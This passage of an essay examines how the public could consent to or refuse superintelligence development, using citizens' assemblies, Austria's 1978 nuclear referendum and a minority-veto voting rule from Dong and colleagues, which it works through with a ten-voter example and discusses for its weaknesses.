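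These exercises had real effects, but the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. They asked how a model should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) puts that decision first in its list of stages at which the public could have a say, before anyone collects data or trains a model. It adds that the answer may be not to use AI at all.

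Members of a citizens' assembly could consider that question more carefully than people answering a poll. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear evidence and debate it over several weekends. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters agreed in a 2018 referendum, so the public made the final decision. An assembly alone doesn't have that authority, because the rest of the public never chose its members.

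Voters have refused a technology in a referendum before. In 1978 Austrians decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch on the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The result was clear, but the vote came after the government had paid for the plant and construction was complete. It also could not protect Austrians from reactors in neighbouring countries. In 2000 the Czech Republic started one at Temelín, not far from the border. A national referendum on superintelligence would have the same weakness on a much larger scale, because it could not protect voters from a system built abroad.

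### A mathematical rule for collective consent

A simple majority vote also lets 51% of people impose a serious danger on the other 49%. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, try to design a fairer rule. In their model, each voter ranks the options and marks which ones she could accept. The rule then produces a list of permitted options, which might include all of them or none. Somebody else chooses from the list later.

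The rule can exclude an option for any of three reasons:

- **Too little support.** Not enough voters accept it.
- **Harm to a minority.** A group of voters all reject it and rank it near the bottom.
- **A clearly better alternative.** For example, some voters reject it, and there is another option that everyone accepts.

For the second reason, a group may block an option that none of its members accepts if:

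size of the group ÷ number of voters who accept the option > 1 − share of all options that every member of the group prefers to it

A larger group can therefore block more, and so can a group that dislikes the option more than nearly everything else. An option that more people reject than accept always fails, because the left side is then greater than 1. This also covers the first reason.

The rule applies the third reason by comparing the remaining options in pairs. For each pair, it counts the voters who accept one option and reject the other, and uses the rankings of voters who reject both. It keeps the option that wins these comparisons, or several options if they tie or beat each other in a circle.

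Dong and colleagues prove that this combined rule gives three guarantees. At least half the voters accept every permitted option. If some options are acceptable to everyone, the rule permits only those. Any group of s voters out of n, provided it is no larger than half, can exclude a share s/(n − s) of the options, however the others vote. Ten voters in a hundred can exclude 10/90 of the options, or about 11%, and forty can exclude 40/60, or about 67%.

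Suppose, for illustration, that ten people vote on four policies for superintelligence.

| Policy | Seven voters | One voter | Two voters | Number who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies decide alone | 1st, accept | 4th, reject | 4th, reject | 7 |
| Companies agree a common pace | 2nd, accept | 3rd, accept | 3rd, reject | 8 |
| A regulator must approve each model | 3rd, accept | 2nd, accept | 2nd, accept | 10 |
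| Permanent ban | 4th, reject | 1st, accept | 1st, accept | 3 |

In a majority vote, letting companies decide alone would pass by seven to three. Under the new rule, the three opponents can block it. Because they all prefer the other three policies, which are three-quarters of the options, their ratio to the other voters must exceed 0.25, and it is 3/7, or about 0.43. The seven can easily block the permanent ban, with a ratio of 7/3.

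The common pace survives this step. Its two opponents have a ratio of 2/8, or 0.25, and would need more than 0.5 to block it because they prefer only half of the options to it. But everyone accepts the regulator, so that is the only option the rule finally permits, even though seven of the ten voters ranked it third. The rule is meant to find an option everyone can accept, even if most people would have preferred another.

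Dong and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated votes and on data from elections, ethical questions put to AI models, kidney allocation and choices for driverless cars. In 37 of 60 kidney cases, majority approval let through at least one option that a minority could have blocked using only its proportional share of veto power, so the problem is not only theoretical. None of these tests involved authorising a dangerous technology.

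### What the rule leaves open

The rule assumes that people vote honestly, but in the example some of them would benefit from voting dishonestly. If three of the seven pretended that they could not accept a regulator, the common pace would beat the regulator by three votes to two and become the only permitted policy, which those three prefer.

Whoever writes the ballot also has power. If the ballot had offered only the first and third policies, the three voters who opposed letting companies decide alone would have preferred only half of the options to that policy. Their ratio of 0.43 would have been too small to block it, and only the final comparison would have removed it. Counting votes cannot establish whether a policy is safe, either. If all ten voters wrongly believed that the regulator could detect a dangerous model, they would all have consented to a danger they did not understand.

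The result also depends on who votes. If ten people who are happy for companies to decide alone join the vote, the three opponents can no longer block, because 3/17 is only about 0.18. A majority excludes that arrangement if the ten newcomers reject it instead. Dong and colleagues take the list of voters as given. Bachmann and colleagues would include everyone an AI system affects, with advocacy groups or regulators speaking for people who lack the expertise. They suggest that a deliberative council could help decide how much weight each group gets, but somebody would first have to decide who sits on the council.

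Superintelligence would affect people in every country, including children and people not yet born, so no ballot could include everyone affected. As with spraying the stratosphere, voters in one country have a better claim to forbid the work temporarily than to accept the risk for everyone else.
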